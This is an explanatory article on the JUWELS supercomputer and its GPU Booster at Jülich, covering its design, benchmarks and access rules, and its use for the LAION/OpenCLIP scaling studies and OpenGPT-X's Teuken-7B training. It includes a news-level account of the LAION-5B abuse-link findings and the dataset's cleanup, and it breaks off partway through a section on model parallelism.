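# JUWELS and its Booster module as a European machine for training AI models

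## How JUWELS was built and became Europe's fastest computer, 2018–2020

JUWELS (Jülich Wizard for European Leadership Science) is a supercomputer at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (JSC), part of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a public research centre near Cologne in western Germany. JSC built the machine in two parts. The Cluster opened to users in July 2018 and consists mostly of ordinary processors. The Booster followed in November 2020 and gets nearly all its speed from 3,744 graphics chips made by the American company Nvidia. The Booster was Europe's fastest computer for its first year and a half. JSC bought both parts chiefly for scientific simulation, but the Booster's chips are also suited to training AI models. JSC has since installed a much larger successor, JUPITER.

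### Some terms

A supercomputer consists of many computers, or nodes, that work on one problem and exchange data over a fast network. An ordinary processor has a few dozen cores, each of which can run complicated instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. GPUs are good at training neural networks because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

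Supercomputer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. A teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18. The figure depends on precision, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Numbers have about sixteen significant digits at 64 bits (FP64) and about three at 16 bits (FP16). Simulations often need FP64 because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI training can use FP16 for most of its calculations, and a chip can perform many more FP16 operations per second. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, uses the Linpack test, which solves a very large system of linear equations at FP64.

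The common way to spread AI training over many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on a different batch of training examples. From its batch it computes a gradient, a list showing in which direction each number in the model (each parameter) should move to reduce the error. The GPUs then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. With K GPUs, one step changes the parameters θ to

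θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

where g₁ to g_K are the gradients and η is a small step size. Kesselheim, Herten and colleagues (2021), in *JUWELS Booster*, note that this has effectively the same result as training on one large batch. They also note the weak point: the averaging forces all the GPUs to communicate, and that can become the bottleneck as the number of GPUs grows. Some rough arithmetic shows how. A model with a billion parameters has a gradient of 2 gigabytes at FP16. In a standard averaging scheme each GPU sends nearly twice that amount, which takes about 0.16 seconds over a link of 25 gigabytes per second. If the GPU needs only 0.1 seconds to compute its gradient, it may well spend more time waiting than calculating. Programmers can soften this by compressing the gradients or by sending parts of them while the computation is still going on.

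### Cluster first, Booster second

The two-part design goes back to 2010, when JSC was running two very different machines. JUROPA was a general-purpose cluster with Intel processors, and JUGENE was an IBM system with a huge number of energy-saving processors. ETP4HPC's white paper *Modular Supercomputing Architecture* recounts how JSC staff debated whether one system could combine JUROPA's flexibility with JUGENE's efficiency. The general trend was to attach graphics cards to the processors in each node, but the Jülich team found this too static because it fixes the ratio of processors to accelerators for every program. They proposed putting the accelerators in a separate machine, the "booster", and connecting it to a normal cluster so that each program could use what it needed from either machine.

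The European Union paid for a test of the design in the DEEP projects (Dynamical Exascale Entry Platform), which began in November 2011 with 16 partners. The small prototype had 128 cluster nodes with a peak of 45 teraflop/s and 384 booster nodes with a peak of 500 teraflop/s (Suarez 2019). JSC then brought the design into regular service with JURECA, which gained a booster in 2017. JUWELS was the next system and was much larger.

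The Cluster and Booster modules of JUWELS share one network, one file system and one job scheduler, and a single job can request nodes in both. In Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Fast and Innovative* (2018), Bernhard Frohwitter, head of the Munich software company ParTec, compared the Booster to a turbocharger: the Cluster runs the complicated parts of a program that do not split well over many processors, and the Booster runs the parts that do. To prepare for the connection, JSC had given the Cluster's network more top-level ports than the Cluster needed, and in 2020 it linked 40 of the 48 top-level switches to the Booster.

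JSC built the Cluster first, probably because of circumstances as well as by design. It had to replace JUQUEEN, an IBM machine from 2012, and a general-purpose system could immediately take over a broad range of work. Lippert and Attig (2018) report in *Update on Jülich Supercomputing Centre (FZJ/JSC)* that the building could not cool JUQUEEN and the Cluster at the same time, so JUQUEEN had to stop before the Cluster started. The hardware for the Booster had not been settled. JURECA's booster used Xeon Phi, an Intel processor with 68 cores, but Intel was moving away from that line. In October 2018 JSC had only begun to draft the technical requirements for the JUWELS Booster.

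The delay was good for AI. A GPU-based Booster bought in 2018 would most likely have used Nvidia's V100, the chip in the Cluster's few GPU nodes. The V100 had 16 gigabytes of memory and reached 7.8 teraflop/s at FP64. By 2020 JSC could buy the A100, which had 40 gigabytes and reached up to 19.5 teraflop/s. When the French company Atos launched its A100 hardware in May 2020, Jülich would be the first site in the world to use it, according to insideHPC's *Atos Launches First Supercomputer Equipped with NVIDIA A100 GPU*.

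Atos built the racks and node hardware of both modules, and a cooling system that runs warm water directly past the chips. ParTec supplied ParaStation, the software that manages the nodes and lets programs run across both modules. Intel supplied the CPUs for the Cluster and AMD those for the Booster, while Nvidia supplied the GPUs. Mellanox, which belonged to Nvidia by the time the Booster opened, supplied the InfiniBand networking, which runs at 100 gigabits per second in the Cluster and 200 in the Booster. Jülich's press office called JUWELS a German–French project in 2018, which fits the architecture, the assembly and much of the system software, although the CPUs and GPUs are American products.

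### Inside the Booster

JSC's technical description, *JUWELS Cluster and Booster* (2021), and a comparison by von St. Vieth in *JUPITER* (2023) show how much the two modules differ.

| | Cluster (2018) | Booster (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,511, plus about 50 with GPUs | 936 |
| Processors per node | two Intel Xeon, 24 cores each | two AMD EPYC, 24 cores each |
| GPUs per node | none (four V100s in the GPU nodes) | four A100s |
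| Peak speed per node, FP64 | 4.15 teraflop/s | 78 teraflop/s |
| Network adapters per node | one, 100 Gbit/s | four, 200 Gbit/s each |
| Peak speed of the module, FP64 | 12 petaflop/s | 73 petaflop/s |

Each Booster node thus combines processors and GPUs, the arrangement the Jülich team had set out to avoid in 2010. This also makes the Booster a complete machine that can handle a training run without the Cluster, so the modular design mattered much less for AI than the decision to buy almost 4,000 GPUs.

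Within a node, the four A100s exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, at 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. For traffic to other nodes, each GPU has its own network adapter, which carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second, a quarter of the NVLink speed. A model too large for the 40 gigabytes of memory on one GPU has to be split over several, and it runs faster if the parts that exchange the most data are kept within one node.

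Two racks of 24 nodes each form a cell, in which two layers of switches let all 48 nodes communicate at full speed. JSC connected the cells in a layout called DragonFly+, which gives every cell ten direct links to every other cell. This layout avoids a third layer of switches and many expensive optical cables, but it reduces capacity between cells. A full cell has 192 adapters but only ten links of the same speed to each other cell. When those links are congested, the network can route data through other cells. JSC expected the reduced capacity to matter only under very particular patterns of communication.

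*JUWELS Booster Early Experiences* (Herten, 2021) gives the number of links between two halves of a group of N cells as ⌊(N/2)²⌋ × 10. All 20 cells therefore have 1,000 links between their halves, which carry 200 terabits per second each way. If every GPU in one half of the Booster sent data to the other half at full speed, the traffic would total about 374 terabits per second, nearly twice what the links can carry. Jobs that run on thousands of GPUs can reach this limit, depending on how they communicate, but jobs that fit into one cell never do.

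The nodes have no disks and read data from JSC's central storage at up to 400 gigabytes per second for the whole Booster, or about 0.1 gigabytes per second for each GPU if all of them read at once. A faster layer of flash storage peaks at 1,400 gigabytes per second. Users share the machine, so the size and length of jobs are also limited. *JUWELS (Cluster + Booster)* (Alvarez, 2021) lists a maximum of 756 nodes and 24 hours for one job in the normal queue, so a training run of several weeks has to save its state, stop and restart many times.

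JSC tested the hardware with 14 invited projects, which ran their first job in May 2020, a month after installation began. Only two of the 14 used deep learning, one for weather forecasts and one for models of learning in the brain. The others simulated systems such as groundwater, plasmas, star clusters and subatomic particles. Herten's list of early complaints includes fluctuating performance, crashing devices and hangs in the library that GPUs use to exchange data. Hangs of this kind would matter again in language-model training.

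### A 73-petaflop machine and an exaflop machine

The A100's speed depends on the number format, mostly because of its Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small blocks of numbers. Kesselheim and colleagues give one chip's peak speed in each format, and multiplying it by 3,744, the number of GPUs in the Booster, gives their combined peak.

| Number format | One A100 (teraflop/s) | 3,744 A100s (petaflop/s) |
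|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 9.7 | 36 |
| FP64, Tensor Cores | 19.5 | 73 |
| FP32 (32 bits), ordinary units | 19.5 | 73 |
| FP16, ordinary units | 78 | 292 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), Tensor Cores | 156 | 584 |
| FP16, Tensor Cores | 312 | 1,168 |

The Booster provides 73 petaflop/s for simulating a protein at FP64 and about 1.17 exaflop/s, sixteen times as much, for training a neural network at FP16 on the same hardware.

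Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Supercomputer Made in Jülich Setting New Benchmarks* (2020) went further and advertised "nearly 2.5 exaflops" of AI performance. That figure most likely rests on the 624 teraflop/s that Nvidia quotes when the chip can skip zeros in specially thinned-out models, which would give 2.3 exaflop/s. Ordinary training does not work that way, so 1.17 exaflop/s is the better figure, though it is still an upper limit. In one of the best early results that Herten reports, researchers at Paderborn University ran a molecular simulation in a mix of FP16 and FP32 on 1,536 GPUs and reached 324 petaflop/s, about two thirds of the FP16 peak for that many chips.

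### Seventh in the world, first in Europe

The Booster entered the TOP500 on 16 November 2020 in seventh place, behind Fugaku in Japan, three American machines and two Chinese ones. TOP500's *Highlights* (2020) records its Linpack performance as 44.1 petaflop/s, which made the Booster the most powerful system in Europe. The next European machine, owned by the Italian energy company Eni, reached 35.5 petaflop/s. The Cluster was listed separately in 44th place. In June 2018 it had ranked 23rd, with 6.2 petaflop/s, and had been the fastest computer in Germany.

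Publications from the time give several other speeds for JUWELS, which are consistent with the 44.1 petaflop/s measured on the Booster alone. The Booster's theoretical peak is 73 petaflop/s at 19.5 teraflop/s per GPU, but the TOP500 lists 70.98. Alvarez splits the lower figure into 70 petaflop/s from the GPUs and one from the processors. The GPU share works out at about 18.7 teraflop/s per GPU, so the difference seems to come from different assumptions about how fast the chips run. The 85 petaflop/s in Jülich's launch announcement is the sum of the theoretical peaks of the Booster (73) and the Cluster (12). The measured 44.1 petaflop/s is higher than the 36 petaflop/s that the GPUs' ordinary FP64 units could deliver, so the Linpack run must have used the Tensor Cores.

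The Green500 ranks the TOP500 machines by Linpack speed per watt. The Booster came third, with 25.0 gigaflop/s per watt at a power draw of 1.76 megawatts. The two systems ahead of it were much smaller. TOP500 (2020) lists them at 90 and 65 kilowatts and ranks them 170th and 330th in speed. The Booster was therefore the most efficient of the 100 fastest computers, as Atos and Jülich both advertised. Much of this efficiency came from the A100, which four of the top five Green500 systems used.

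These results are weak evidence of AI training performance. Linpack runs at FP64 and does many calculations for each number it fetches from memory, which makes almost any machine look good. On HPCG, which moves far more data per calculation, the Booster reached 1.28 petaflop/s, less than 2% of its peak, though this was still the fifth-best result in the world according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2020). HPL-AI allows lower precision, which is closer to how AI hardware is used, but it also solves equations rather than training a model. No short benchmark shows whether a machine can feed training data to thousands of GPUs for weeks without a fault.

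Kesselheim and colleagues tested the Booster on actual training tasks, using the code that Nvidia had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for its own A100 machine, Selene. They used twice as many nodes because Selene has eight GPUs per node and the Booster has four. On image recognition, translation and a language model, the Booster came close to Nvidia's throughput. They measured examples processed per second and did not report the official MLPerf score, which is the time a model needs to reach a set accuracy. This is decent evidence that the Booster was as good a training machine as Nvidia's own, GPU for GPU, at least on small and well-tuned models. The network also performed well in an early test on images, where Herten shows a training speed-up on 1,024 GPUs of about 94% of the ideal.

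The Booster fell to eighth place in 2021 but stayed ahead of every other European system. It lost the European lead on 30 May 2022 to LUMI in Finland, which TOP500 (2022) lists third in the world with 151.9 petaflop/s, more than three times the Booster's result. Adastra in France also overtook it, with 46.1 petaflop/s. This left the Booster eleventh in the world and third in Europe about eighteen months after its debut.

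### Who pays and who may use it

JUWELS is a national machine, unlike LUMI, which belongs to a joint European programme and is hosted by a consortium of ten countries. The German research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay for JUWELS's purchase and operation through the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing (GCS), the alliance of Germany's three national computing centres in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching near Munich. The Helmholtz Association, the group of research centres to which Jülich belongs, paid for extra capacity for its own Earth-system and AI researchers.

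Researchers compete for time on JUWELS rather than buying it. GCS invites proposals twice a year, and scientists in the applicant's field review them. JSC also checks whether the program can use the machine efficiently. The first call to include the Booster opened in July 2020. According to HPCwire (2020), it was open to researchers at German universities and publicly funded research institutions, and to those at international institutions with a significant German share. Start-ups and volunteer groups are not on that list and would in practice need an eligible partner. Helmholtz researchers in Earth science and in AI can apply through separate routes.

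Other European scientists could win time on JUWELS with a good enough proposal through PRACE, a partnership of 26 countries that shared time on its members' largest computers. This access was the main sense in which JUWELS was a European resource, since German taxpayers funded it and a German centre ran it. The EU played an earlier and smaller part through the DEEP research that produced the design.

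Applicants state their needs in core-hours (one processor core running for one hour), and JSC converts these into floating-point operations using each module's peak speed. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Apply for computing time* explains that a core-hour represents very different amounts of computing on different modules. Nodes in both parts of JUWELS have 48 processor cores, so by the peak speeds above, a core-hour on the Booster equals about nineteen on the Cluster.

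In the 2020 call, a project counted as "large-scale" if it needed at least 2% of a system's yearly computing time. On the Booster, that is roughly 75 GPUs running all year, or the entire machine for one week.

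## Image models and the work with LAION, 2021–2025

JSC researchers were among the Booster's early AI users, and Kesselheim and colleagues described several of their projects in a 2021 paper. The MLPerf runs, in which the Booster nearly matched Nvidia's Selene, used code that Nvidia had carefully tuned. The JSC teams' own programs had more mixed results, which give a better idea of what an ordinary research group could expect.

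### JSC's own tests

The satellite-image team trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-152, to label land cover in BigEarthNet, an archive of 590,326 small satellite images. One pass through the training data (an epoch) took about 2,550 seconds on one node and about 50 seconds on 64 nodes, a 51-fold speed-up and an efficiency of 80%. Over the full 100 epochs, the training time fell from about three days to less than an hour and a half, with no loss of accuracy. Training on 64 nodes used about 25% more GPU time than training on one, which matters to a project with a fixed allocation.

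A weather model scaled much less well. It predicted temperatures over Europe for the next 12 hours from the previous 12, and one epoch took 50 minutes on a single GPU. Since such a model can need 100 epochs, the team spread the work over more GPUs. Efficiency was still 90% on 16 GPUs, but beyond 32 the time per training step became erratic. The team suspected slow data loading, communication or poorly used GPUs, but had not found the cause by publication. The volume of gradient data is very unlikely to have been the problem, since the model had only 429,251 parameters and its gradient took up less than 2 megabytes, but a model that small leaves each GPU little to compute between exchanges.

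In the largest of these early runs, JSC trained a ResNet-152x4, a much wider network with 928 million parameters. The training took 81 hours on 256 GPUs and used ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. The aim was transfer learning, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset (pre-training) and then adapts to a small specialised one, in this case chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients.

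Cherti and Jitsev (2021), in *Effect of Pre-Training Scale*, tested whether more pre-training helps with X-rays. They pre-trained a small and a large network on either photographs or up to 873,000 chest X-rays, then adapted both to various X-ray datasets. On the large X-ray datasets, the large network did about as well or better after pre-training on ImageNet-21k photographs as after pre-training on X-rays. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, it scored 83.9 after ImageNet-21k and 75.2 after X-rays, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. On small datasets, pre-training on X-rays worked better. The large network recognised tuberculosis with 91% accuracy after X-rays and 81% after photographs. When the network saw only a few examples of each disease, a larger pre-training scale brought no clear benefit. ImageNet-21k is also sixteen times the size of the X-ray collection, so the comparison doesn't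 separate the effect of image type from that of dataset size. The results still gave JSC a practical reason to pre-train on very large general datasets, if it could find them.

### LAION's datasets

In 2021 the largest image-text datasets belonged to companies. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on 400 million private pairs, and Google later used 6.6 billion for a similar model called BASIC. According to the *Datasheet for LAION-5B dataset*, the closest public collection had 100 million images and videos.

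LAION, a non-profit association registered in Germany, set out to close this gap. Its members, many of whom met on the chat platform Discord, took image links and their captions from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They used one of OpenAI's published CLIP models to discard pairs in which the caption did not match the image. LAION released LAION-400M in 2021, with about 400 million English pairs, and LAION-5B in 2022, with 5.85 billion pairs in many languages. The English part of LAION-5B, called LAION-2B, has 2.3 billion pairs.

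Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti of JSC also belong to LAION, and both co-wrote *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the larger dataset. Jitsev supervised and coordinated the grants of computing time on the Booster. Through them, LAION had the eligible partner that a volunteer group needs to get time from GCS. LAION later called for a much larger public facility.

### How CLIP learns, and why it needs large batches

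CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. A training step works as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of N images with their captions.
2. The image network turns each image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text network turns each caption into a vector of the same length.
3. The program computes the similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j, which gives an N × N table. The N correct pairs lie on its diagonal.
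4. For each image, the program turns the similarities into probabilities and checks how much probability the correct caption receives. It then does the same for each caption across all the images.
5. The program adjusts both networks so that correct pairs become more similar and wrong pairs less so.

For the images, the error that training reduces (the loss) is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij / τ) ]

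where τ is a scale factor. The loss for the captions has the same form, and training uses the average of the two.

Nobody has to label the images, and the finished model can sort pictures into categories it never trained on. A user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the text whose vector is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification. The usual test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

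The batch size matters because the other captions in the batch serve as the wrong answers. With two pairs, the model can be right half the time by guessing. With tens of thousands, many captions almost fit, and the model has to learn finer differences. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) also gives a formal argument, taken from earlier work. For a batch of N pairs with loss L, the information that images and captions share is at least log N − L. Since L cannot fall below zero, this lower bound cannot exceed log N, and a larger batch raises that limit.

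OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, and the LAION team went up to about 88,000. No single GPU can process that many images at once, so the batch is split across GPUs. The loss for one image depends on every caption in the batch, including those on other GPUs, so the GPUs must exchange their vectors as well as the gradients they exchange in ordinary data parallelism. At 32-bit precision, the full table for 88,000 pairs would fill about 31 of an A100's 40 gigabytes of memory, so the team had each GPU compute only the rows and columns for its own pairs. For OpenAI's batch size, with 256 pairs on each GPU, this reduced the memory from 4 gigabytes to 64 megabytes without changing the gradients.

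Cherti and colleagues chose the largest batches to keep close to a thousand GPUs busy. In their control runs, increasing the batch size from about 32,000 pairs to between 64,000 and 88,000 changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Beaumont (2022) suspected in *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* that batches of up to 159,000 helped further, but did not test this systematically.

### The training runs

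The team used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and trained 29 models for its main study. Each model's name gives the size of its image network (B for base, L for large, H for huge, g for giant) and the width in pixels of the patches it cuts each image into. According to Beaumont, Ross Wightman trained L/14, one of the three largest models, on the Booster, and Beaumont himself trained the other two, H/14 and g/14, on a cluster that the London company Stability AI ran in Amazon's cloud.

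| | L/14 | H/14 | g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Booster | Stability AI's cluster | Stability AI's cluster |
| Parameters | 428 million | 986 million | 1.37 billion |
| Image-text pairs seen, with repeats | 34 billion | 34 billion | 13 billion |
| A100 GPUs | 384 | 824 | 800 |
| Running time (hours) | 319 | 279 | 137 |
| GPU-hours | 122,509 | 229,665 | 109,392 |
| ImageNet accuracy, zero-shot | 75.2% | 78.0% | 76.7% |

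H/14, the best-known model of the series, was not trained on the Booster, although the study as a whole often appears under JSC's name. The Booster was big enough, since the largest experiments in the study used 1,520 GPUs, nearly twice as many as H/14 needed. The reason was more likely the supply of GPU time. H/14 alone took almost twice as many GPU-hours as L/14, and Stability AI was offering GPUs.

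The supplement to *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* shows how efficiently L/14 training scaled, relative to a single node, on nodes with four A100s each, the same layout as the Booster's.

| GPUs | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| 32 | 98.8% |
| 128 | 97.3% |
| 256 | 94.8% |
| 512 | 91.0% |
| 1,024 | 84.4% |

A run on 1,024 GPUs wastes the equivalent of 160 of them. This is still a good result, and better than the satellite model's 80% efficiency on 256 GPUs, because L/14 does far more calculation for each image and so spends a smaller share of its time on communication.

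The Booster limits each job to 24 hours, so a 319-hour run needs at least 14 jobs. Resuming in the middle of an epoch normally requires a record of which of the two billion pairs the model has already trained on. The team kept no such record and drew pairs at random, so some came up more than once. In tests on smaller models, this changed results by no more than 0.3 points.

The worst problem was instability. About halfway through the L/14, H/14 and g/14 runs, the loss began to rise, and Beaumont reports that it levelled off at around 11. With a batch of 79,000 pairs, a model guessing at random has a loss of log 79,000 ≈ 11.3, so the models had lost nearly everything they had learned. The team tried lower learning rates, limits on the size of gradients and changes to the network, with little success. Training became stable when they replaced FP16 with bfloat16, another 16-bit format that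 has fewer significant digits but covers a much wider range of values. The team suspected that the large intermediate values that large models tend to produce had exceeded the range of FP16. The change also made H/14 train 40% faster, from 30 to 42 images per second on each GPU.

Faulty GPUs also delayed training. All GPUs have to finish a step before any can start the next, so one frozen or slow GPU holds up hundreds of others. Beaumont wrote a small program to find bad GPUs and exclude them before a run.

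### What the scaling study found

Cherti and colleagues studied how much CLIP improves with more computing and whether the improvement depends on the data. They varied the model (five sizes), the dataset (80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion image-text pairs) and the number of pairs seen in training (3, 13 or 34 billion). They trained every combination for the three smaller models, but had enough computing for only one run each of H/14 and g/14.

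The error rate E fell with the amount of computing C along a power law, E = βC^α. For zero-shot classification on ImageNet, α was −0.11, so ten times the computing reduces the error by about 22%, and halving it would take more than 500 times. Model size, dataset size and the number of examples seen also have to grow together. After 13 billion examples, B/32 did no better with the 2.3 billion pairs than with the smaller dataset (62.5% against 63.2%), but after 34 billion it did (66.5% against 64.1%).

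OpenAI's models improved faster with scale on ImageNet, with α = −0.16. The LAION models improved faster on image retrieval, where the model finds the right picture for a caption. The two L/14 models, which have the same architecture, show the difference. They were almost equal on ImageNet, with 75.5% for OpenAI's and 75.2% for LAION's. On MS-COCO retrieval, the correct image was among the top five in 61% of cases for OpenAI's model and 71% for LAION's.

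Cherti and colleagues think the data explain this. OpenAI may have chosen its pairs in a way that favoured ImageNet's categories, while LAION kept pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as similar, which is close to the retrieval task itself. This is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it because the dataset is private. The curve for OpenAI's models rests on only three models of the same type, though a set of older OpenAI networks showed the same pattern. The LAION curve also has a weakness, because its models saw each pair about fifteen times (34 billion examples from a dataset of 2.3 billion), and models learn less from repeated data than from new data.

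The supplement lists 1,058,318 GPU-hours and 370 megawatt-hours of electricity for the whole study, without dividing these totals between the two machines. Excluding H/14 and g/14, at most 719,000 GPU-hours remain for the Booster, equal to about eight days of the entire machine. The energy figures look estimated rather than measured, because they work out at 350 watts per GPU for every run. In its Green500 test, the Booster drew about 470 watts per GPU, including processors and network. At that rate, the study would have used nearly 500 megawatt-hours.

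### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) puts the number of suspected cases at more than 3,000, about a third of them confirmed. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Thiel also thought that a scrape of the whole internet should at most have stayed within a research operation, and that LAION should have checked it far more rigorously before making it public. The Stanford report advised developers to withdraw image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible.

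LAION (2023) replied that its datasets contain only links to public web pages, not images, and that it had developed its own filters. It withdrew LAION-5B the same day. In a longer reply, LAION (2024) accepted that illegal links had slipped through, but complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. It also argued that outsiders could find the problem only because the dataset was open. This is a fair point, since nobody can inspect OpenAI's 400 million pairs in the same way, but openness also let anyone download the links before the check took place.

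LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion pairs. It compared its data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and links, supplied by the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel. This let it remove matches without opening them. It removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed, and links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. A stricter second version also leaves out most pornography.

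LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead. That limit applies only to material the partner organisations already knew about, since a list of fingerprints cannot rule out unknown images. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough. The defence that LAION distributed only links is rather weak for a computing centre, because training on the dataset requires downloading and storing the images. The English subset that the OpenCLIP team used contained 459 of the 1,129 matches from the Canadian list.

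### CLIP against MaMMUT

LAION and JSC used the cleaned data in their next large study. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, compared CLIP with MaMMUT, a design from Google that learns to write captions as well as to match them. Most comparisons of this kind test each method at one or two sizes. Nezhurina and colleagues took 15 model configurations and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3 billion examples, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computing:

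E(C) = A · (C + B)^(−α) + E₀

The added term E₀ is an error that no amount of computing removes. Training was kept short enough that the models saw each pair no more than about twice, which avoids the main weakness of the 2022 study.

CLIP was better in small runs and MaMMUT in large ones. On ImageNet and on retrieval, their curves crossed between 10^19 and 10^20 operations with each of three open datasets. Judging by the speed of the team's largest run, this is very roughly 140 to 1,400 GPU-hours. A group with only a few GPUs could therefore easily have picked the wrong method for large runs. The team also found that SigLIP, a popular variant of CLIP, had no advantage over CLIP when both were trained on the same data.

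DataComp, another open collection, gave better classification than Re-LAION and about equal retrieval. A third dataset, DFN, beat both, though the team tested it only in smaller runs. Re-LAION again did better than OpenAI's data on retrieval and worse on classification, which supports the 2022 result. Re-LAION is link-based, and about 30% of the links the team tried no longer worked, which left 1.4 billion pairs out of roughly 2 billion. Later researchers will therefore not be able to download exactly the same data.

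As a final test, the team trained a large MaMMUT model on 12.8 billion examples, using 1,024 A100s for about a day and a half. It reached 80.3% on ImageNet, against 79.2% for a CLIP model of similar size trained on the same data and number of examples. The curve had predicted 82.0% for MaMMUT (range 81.5% to 82.6%). Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repetition, since the model was trained on each pair about nine times. However, the CLIP model's data was repeated just as often, and its result fell within its predicted range. Either repetition harms MaMMUT more, or the curve overestimated MaMMUT's lead. MaMMUT also needs about 20% more computing for the same number of examples, so its 1.1-point lead would be smaller if both models used the same amount of computing.

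The experiments behind the curves took 2.27 million GPU-hours, more than twice the total of the 2022 study. Nearly all of this was on A100s, and it would have occupied the whole Booster for about 25 days. Besides the Booster, the team had time on LEONARDO, a European supercomputer in Italy, on JSC's smaller JURECA and on JEDI, a prototype for JUPITER. The paper lists the energy use as 587,000 megawatt-hours. This must be a mistake for kilowatt-hours, because megawatt-hours would mean about 260 kilowatts per GPU.

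## OpenGPT-X and the training of Teuken-7B, 2022–2025

In January 2022 a German consortium began work on a large language model that it would also train on the Booster. Two institutes of the applied-research organisation Fraunhofer, IAIS and IIS, led the project, called OpenGPT-X. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Startschuss für OpenGPT-X* (2022), the ten partners included Forschungszentrum Jülich, TU Dresden, the AI company Aleph Alpha, the cloud provider IONOS and the broadcaster WDR. The federal economics ministry covered €14.9 million of the €19 million budget through its support for Gaia-X, a European programme for shared data infrastructure. The project was planned for three years but ran three months longer, until 31 March 2025.

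### A plan from before ChatGPT

The consortium wrote its proposal in the summer of 2021, project leader Nicolas Flores-Herr recalls in *KI 'Made in Germany'*, a Telekom MMS podcast from early 2025. It wanted to match OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was not open. The launch announcement promised a European model of comparable size, at first in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. The consortium delivered Teuken-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and covers all 24 official EU languages.

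After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users came to expect an assistant that follows instructions, whereas GPT-3 had mainly continued a text. Meta then released its Llama models, which anyone could download and adapt, so OpenGPT-X now had open alternatives. Llama also showed how much a small model gains from very long training. Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024) explain in *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* that they had planned to train on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), already more than the usual rule for efficient use of computing suggests for a model of this size. After Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, they doubled their target to 6 trillion.

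The smaller size also had advantages. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (Penke, John and colleagues, 2025), the JSC team's account of the project, notes that small models became more important in industry because companies can run them on limited hardware.

### Spreading the model over 40-gigabyte GPUs

Even 7 billion parameters are too many for one of the Booster's GPUs. Training at 16-bit precision typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer, which works out each update and keeps three 32-bit numbers per parameter. That makes 112 gigabytes, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation (activations), and an A100 on the Booster has 40. Simple data parallelism, with a full copy of the model on every GPU, is therefore impossible. OpenGPT-X combined three methods:

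- **Tensor parallelism (TP)** splits the tables of numbers inside each layer, so that several GPUs work on the same layer at once. They have to combine their results twice per layer, and twice more when computing the gradients.
- **Pipeline parallelism (PP)** gives each GPU a different group of layers. The program cuts a batch into micro-batches, which pass from one GPU to the next as on an assembly line.
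- **Data parallelism (DP)** works as usual, except that each copy of the model is spread over several GPUs.

The number of GPUs is the product of the three:

GPUs = TP × PP × DP

Penke and colleagues tested combinations of TP and PP on 64 A100s, using a 6.6-billion-parameter model almost identical to Teuken. With TP = 1 and PP = 4, four GPUs hold one copy of the model, and DP = 64 / (1 × 4) = 16 copies run side by side. Teuken has 32 layers, so each GPU would hold eight. Each copy processed 16 text sequences per step, for a total of 256 across all copies. This layout was faster than the other two with 16 copies (TP = 2 with PP = 2, and TP = 4 with PP = 1).

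Pipeline parallelism leaves GPUs idle for part of each step, because the last GPU has no work at the start and the first one runs out before the end. With p stages and m micro-batches, the idle share is roughly (p − 1) / (m + p − 1), or 16% for four stages and 16 micro-batches. Tensor parallelism avoids this idle time but moves far more data. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the activations after one of Teuken's layers take up about 34 megabytes. With TP = 2, each GPU sends that amount four times per layer, or about 4.3 gigabytes over 32 layers. This takes 0.04 seconds over the Booster's NVLink at 100 gigabytes per second and 0.17 seconds over one of its network adapters at 25 gigabytes per second. A pipeline stage passes only 34 megabytes forward and the same amount back.

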